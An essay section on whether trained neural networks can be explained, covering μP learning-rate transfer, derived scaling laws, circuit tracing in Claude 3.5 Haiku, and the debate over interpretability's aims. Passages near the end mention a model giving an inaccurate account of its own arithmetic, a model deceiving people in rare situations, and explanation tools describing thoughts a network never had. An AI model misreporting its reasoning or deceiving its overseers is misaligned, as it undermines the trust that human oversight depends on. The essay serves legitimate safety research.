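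The chasm Kapoor and colleagues describe is a more precise version of the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus said there might be a serious problem ahead, while they say where they think it is and plan to repeat their test as models improve. This reason for caution will lose most of its force if reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers. But if reviewers keep rejecting the papers while machines prove harder and harder theorems, Patel's comparison between mathematics and AI research will look much weaker.

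None of these arguments relies on vitalism. When Muehlhauser wrote in 2013, machines had done so little that a general lesson from the history of science could reasonably affect a forecast about them. Such a lesson matters much less now. Suppose two people draw opposite lessons from vitalism, and one starts with a 10% probability that machines can do original mathematics while the other starts with 90%. They then see a result that is 1,000 times as likely if machines can do it as if they can't. Their probabilities rise to about 99.1% and 99.99%, so their disagreement about vitalism no longer makes any practical difference.

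The evidence about open-ended research is much weaker, so forecasts about it still depend partly on people's starting opinions. The next round of reviews will help improve those forecasts more than the history of solved mysteries such as the synthesis of urea.

Progress in machines is much less useful for predicting whether scientists will explain natural intelligence. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, neuroscientists wouldn't learn from the proof how a brain plans a journey.

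## Whether trained neural networks will be explained

Anthropic's researchers can't explain in any detail how Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis either. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's interpretability research, they write of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

One difference from the old mysteries supports the third conclusion, that somebody will explain such machines. Physicists couldn't explain the Sun until they had discovered the atomic nucleus, but a trained network has no undiscovered parts. Engineers can record every weight (a parameter that sets how strongly one artificial neuron affects another), every activation and every step of training. They can also repeat the training with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a brain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*,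 adds that physicists have to ask whether their equations match the world, whereas a network is itself made of mathematics and code.

In principle, a person could work out a language model's next word with pencil and paper. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this would take roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications, or about 4,400 years at one a second. The finished pages would contain every cause of the word but would explain it poorly, just as quantum field theory is a poor explanation of how a car's differential works. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the main obstacle as complexity, not opacity.

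Networks are also harder to explain in one respect, because AI companies replace their models every year or so, and an explanation of an old model helps with a new one only if the two work alike. Biologists could take as long as they needed to explain heredity, because it worked the same way in 1953 as it had in 1869.

### Three questions about a network

People who ask for an explanation of neural networks may want an answer to any of three questions.

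| Question | Example | What would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How do networks learn? | How much better does a model predict text after training on twice as much of it? | Laws that hold for many different networks |
| How does one network do one task? | How does a particular model add two-digit numbers? | An account of the parts that do the task and how they work together |
| Why did a network give one answer? | Why did a model recommend this drug for this patient? | The steps that led from the prompt to the answer |

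Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. Biologists understood natural selection long before anyone knew how bats navigate, and a cardiologist who knows how hearts work may not know why a particular patient's heart stopped.

### The case for a theory of learning

Simon and thirteen colleagues mainly address how networks learn. They predict a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, and offer five lines of evidence that it is already emerging.

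Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. In a deep linear network, for example, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. A single table could do everything the trained network does, but the network learns in a surprisingly complicated way. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, under certain starting conditions, such a network learns the patterns in its data one after another, strongest first. Realistic networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

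Other problems get easier when theorists imagine an infinitely large network. Physicists similarly derive the ideal gas law by treating a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules, and the law works well for real gases. The internal representations of an infinitely wide network either hardly change during training or adapt to the data, depending on the scale of its starting weights. Networks of ordinary size show both behaviours.

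Some overall measurements also follow simple laws. Researchers can picture training as a descent through a landscape in which height represents error. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step, and the sharpest curvature at the network's position typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. The value 2/η comes from considering a bowl of curvature c, where each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c is more than 2/η, every step overshoots the bottom and ends up further away on the other side. For example, if η is 0.1 and c is 25, the factor is −1.5. In a real network, these growing swings push the network towards flatter ground. Nobody has a good quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises to that level in realistic networks.

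The fourth line of evidence is that theorists have worked out how some hyperparameters should change as a network grows. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training.

Finally, different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. If this similarity is general, an explanation of one model could still apply to the model that replaces it. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

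The solved networks are the weakest part of this evidence, because theorists chose them for being solvable. The work on hyperparameters is more persuasive, because engineers use it to train large models.

### Carrying a learning rate to a larger network

Training takes too long if the learning rate is too low and breaks down if it is too high. Engineers usually find a good value by trial and error, which is too expensive for a very large model. They would like to tune a small network and copy the setting to the large one, but ordinarily this doesn't work. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten as the network's width, the number of neurons in a layer, rose from 256 to 8,192.

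A very small example shows why. Suppose that a network has one input, x, one output, and n neurons between them. Its output is

f(x) = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ) x

where the U's are the weights into the middle neurons and the V's are the weights out of them. Engineers usually start with random weights, with a typical size of 1 for each U and 1/√n for each V. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is about 1 at any width.

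With a learning rate of 1, one training step adds θU to each V and θV to each U, where θ is a number that depends on the error. The new sum contains the term

θ (U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²)

Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel, and the term is about θn. One step therefore moves the network's output 32 times as far at width 8,192 as at width 256.

The maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, corrects for this. In the example, it starts each V at a typical size of 1/n, divides the V's learning rate by n and multiplies the U's learning rate by n. The troublesome term is then about θ at every width, and the other terms don't grow with width either. For large language models, which engineers usually train with the Adam method, the main rule is to divide the hidden layers' learning rate by the same factor that multiplies the width. If 0.004 works best at width 256, a network of width 4,096,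 which is 16 times as wide, should use 0.00025.

*Tensor Programs V* describes a test on a version of the language model GPT-3. The researchers tuned the settings of a network with 40 million parameters and copied them to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model. The large model outperformed the published GPT-3 of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the new model also used a different attention mechanism and more precise arithmetic.

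The theory now seems to have given the right rule but largely the wrong reason why it works. μP assumes that a layer's updates stay aligned with the signals reaching it, while its weights remain nearly random with respect to those signals. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption while training language models and found that it held only briefly at the start. For the rest of training, the learning rate carried over because of weight decay, a routine step that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. They could largely replace μP's scaling with a more gradual start to training.

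*Tensor Programs V* also didn't explain why the best learning rate stops changing at widths where the network's performance is still improving, and nobody else had either. Copying settings is useful only because this happens. Even so, Kosson and colleagues could find the error because the theory, unlike vague explanations such as *élan vital*, made assumptions precise enough to measure.

### An exponent that theory can't supply

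A language model's loss is its average penalty for poor predictions. As engineers add training text, parameters or computation, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. For training text, the part of the loss that more text could remove is roughly proportional to

P^(−α)

where P is the amount of text. The exponent α determines how much a company gains from collecting more. Engineers find it by training a series of models and fitting a curve to the results. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can reliably predict such exponents in advance across realistic settings, and they consider this a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws. Researchers don't even know how far the exponents depend on the data and how far on the design of the network.

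Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have come closest. They argue that more text helps mainly by letting a model use words that are further back. Their derivation has three steps:

1. The correlation between words n places apart weakens in proportion to n^(−β). In a sample of P words, random noise in the correlations is about 1/√P, so a model can detect only the ones stronger than this. The furthest distance it can use therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).
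2. Someone who knows the previous n words is still uncertain about the next one. The part of this uncertainty that still earlier words could remove shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ).
3. Putting the distance from step 1 into step 2 gives α = γ/(2β).

For a collection of short stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so α should be about 0.185. Each doubling of the text should then remove about 12% of the avoidable loss. For Wikipedia articles, the formula gives an α of 0.141, or about 9% per doubling. Both predictions matched the training results within the margins of error.

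This is real progress, but the tests involved distances of only a few dozen words or word fragments. Current models train on trillions of them and can use more than 100,000 at once. The formula also covers only cases where performance is limited by the amount of text rather than by computing power. Cagnetta and colleagues had to train networks to estimate γ, so the formula isn't quite a prediction made before any training.

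### Objections and the comparison with physics

One of the objections Simon and colleagues answer is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that successful large networks are recent and have given researchers much more to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This seems right, since a few decades of failure is weak evidence that no theory will ever be found.

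A second objection is that theorists understand only very simple networks, which are nothing like a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory is a long way off, but say that partial theories, such as those about learning rates, are already useful. Their usefulness is a good reason to do the work, but it doesn't show that partial theories will ever add up to a complete one.

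Others say that a theory of weights is too detailed to reveal what matters, which is a model's overall behaviour, such as whether it deceives people. Simon and colleagues answer that people will need to study networks at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Some critics want a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues reply that both are necessary.

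The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. The paper replies that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI, and that human oversight requires a theory people can read. The paper dates from April 2026, and the mathematical results that AI produced later that year seem to weaken the second reply.

The comparison with physics is also a small track-record argument. Simon and colleagues note that Kepler, Boyle, Ohm and others found simple laws that physicists later explained, and they expect deep learning to develop in the same way. But they leave out regularities that later failed. In the eighteenth century, astronomers found a simple formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. It fitted Uranus, discovered in 1781, but was far off for Neptune, discovered in 1846, and most astronomers now think it was a coincidence.

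Nguyen also points out that laws of physics hold far from where people discovered them. For example, the gravity that pulls a stone to the ground also keeps the Moon in orbit. Predictions about neural networks, however, usually apply only in closely related settings.

The comparison with gases has another limit. Molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, so an engineer can learn most of what there is to know about the gas from averages such as pressure and temperature. But different weights in a network help to store different facts, and two models with the same loss could give opposite advice about a medicine. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics won't resolve questions about meaning, and leave those to interpretability.

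### Tracing one answer

If you ask a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it may work out that the state is Texas and then find the capital, or it may have memorised the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated which happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

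Looking at single neurons doesn't help much, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, with 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method, which has four main steps:

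1. Run the prompt through the replacement, adding correction terms wherever it differs from the original model.
2. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
3. Discard the weak connections, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
4. Return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and see whether the answer changes as expected.

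In the Dallas example, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the word "capital" to produce the answer "Austin". A shortcut also ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step was real, because changing the state wouldn't have produced the right new capital if the model had only memorised "Austin".

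The model's own explanations are not a substitute for examining its features, because they can be wrong. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features gave a total of about 92, another gave the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, which they call a biased sample, and even these revealed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method left its correction terms uninterpreted and couldn't explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another. In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to add attention to the graphs.

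The method is also slow. An experienced researcher usually needed one or two hours to get an overall picture from a graph, and longer to test it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that looking for dangerous reasoning and finding none would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, since they could easily have missed it.

### Ambitious and pragmatic researchers

These limits have divided the field. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would instead choose problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on test tasks. Wiblin notes that the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, so a shortage of researchers is not the obvious reason for the change.

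*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies that the old project is still making progress, as researchers keep finding simpler and more accurate circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. One of its examples is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), for which Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had few connections. One model could end a quotation in a computer program with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. The researchers found one neuron that detected quotation marks and another that distinguished the two kinds. An attention step then carried this information to the end of the quotation.

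That is a complete mechanistic explanation of a very simple task. It also suggests that engineers can redesign networks to make them easier to explain, an option that no one studying the old mysteries had. Biologists, for example, couldn't redesign heredity. But at present, Gao and colleagues' models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones with the same abilities.

The two camps disagree partly about how to recognise progress. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge methods by their scores on practical tasks, the methods that score well will survive whether or not they produce understanding. A reader of Nanda's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comments that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. This supports letting some people pursue understanding for its own sake, but gives no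 reason to expect them to succeed.

A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* worries that researchers might find a good explanation for every small group of inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. They could then say why a model gave any particular answer, but not how it does the task in general. Nobody knows whether large models are like this.

### Arguments for lasting opacity

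Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording gave a reason for pessimism about explaining trained networks in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to write a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's millions of weights contain what it has learned about many kinds of object. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that any description of those weights complete enough to capture what the network does would be too long for a person to understand.

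If Lillicrap and Kording are right, nobody will ever write a short and complete account of a large trained network. An encyclopedia can't be reduced to a page either, but people can still explain how its editors organised it and look up a single entry. The argument also leaves room for a theory of learning, which Lillicrap and Kording recommended looking for. They suggested that neuroscientists might make more progress by studying how brains develop and learn than by describing the brains that result.

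Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the dangers of AI, argues more broadly in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. If a decision depends on a million small factors, any explanation simple enough for a person to understand has to leave some of them out.

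This rules out perfect explanations, but scientists don't usually ask for them. A good explanation of the heart doesn't describe every muscle cell, and the ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules. But it is hard to know what is safe to leave out. If a model deceives people only in one rare situation, a summary that is accurate in every other situation could omit the most important thing about the model.

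In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham study mathematically how hard it is to find circuits. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest set of neurons that can produce a certain behaviour without the rest of the network. A network with only 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, for many problems of this kind no method is fast in every case, even one that avoids checking every set. For some of them, even an approximate answer can't always be found quickly.

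These results rule out a fast method for finding the smallest circuit that works for every network. Like the proof that learning human behaviour takes too long, they cover the worst cases, and the networks that engineers train may be much easier to analyse. Gao and colleagues deliberately made theirs easier. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some more modest searches are fast. For example, a researcher can quickly find a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour and contains at least one part it can't do without, although the circuit may be much larger than necessary.

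None of the three arguments shows that a theory of learning is impossible or that researchers can't trace individual answers. They count most strongly against a complete account of everything one large network does, and the experience of Lindsey and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Unlike the argument for cognitive closure, they concern the length of an explanation or the time it takes to find one, not concepts that people can't form.

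### Who has to understand

A large group might manage an explanation that is too long for one person, since researchers can divide a network into parts but can't divide a single missing concept. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that AI systems that form hypotheses and run experiments could investigate systems too complicated for unaided human science. Neural networks are an obvious candidate for this kind of investigation.

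If such a system described a language model's workings in ten million steps, each of which a person could follow, nobody could read the whole description, just as nobody can read all of the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematicians knew exactly what that proof had to establish, whereas nobody has defined as exactly what it means to explain a model. Researchers could still test the description by changing parts of the model and checking whether the model behaved as predicted.

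As with a theory of the brain that nobody could follow, this might satisfy an engineer who wants to stop a model from inventing references, but not someone curious about how the model thinks.

Safety is harder, because people who rely on a machine's explanation must also trust the machine that produced it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes tools that translate a network's activations into ordinary sentences. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the tool may describe thoughts the network never had. Because the sentences are easy to understand, people may believe them without checking. If the same training process produced both the explaining machine and the model it describes, both might have the fault that people were looking for.
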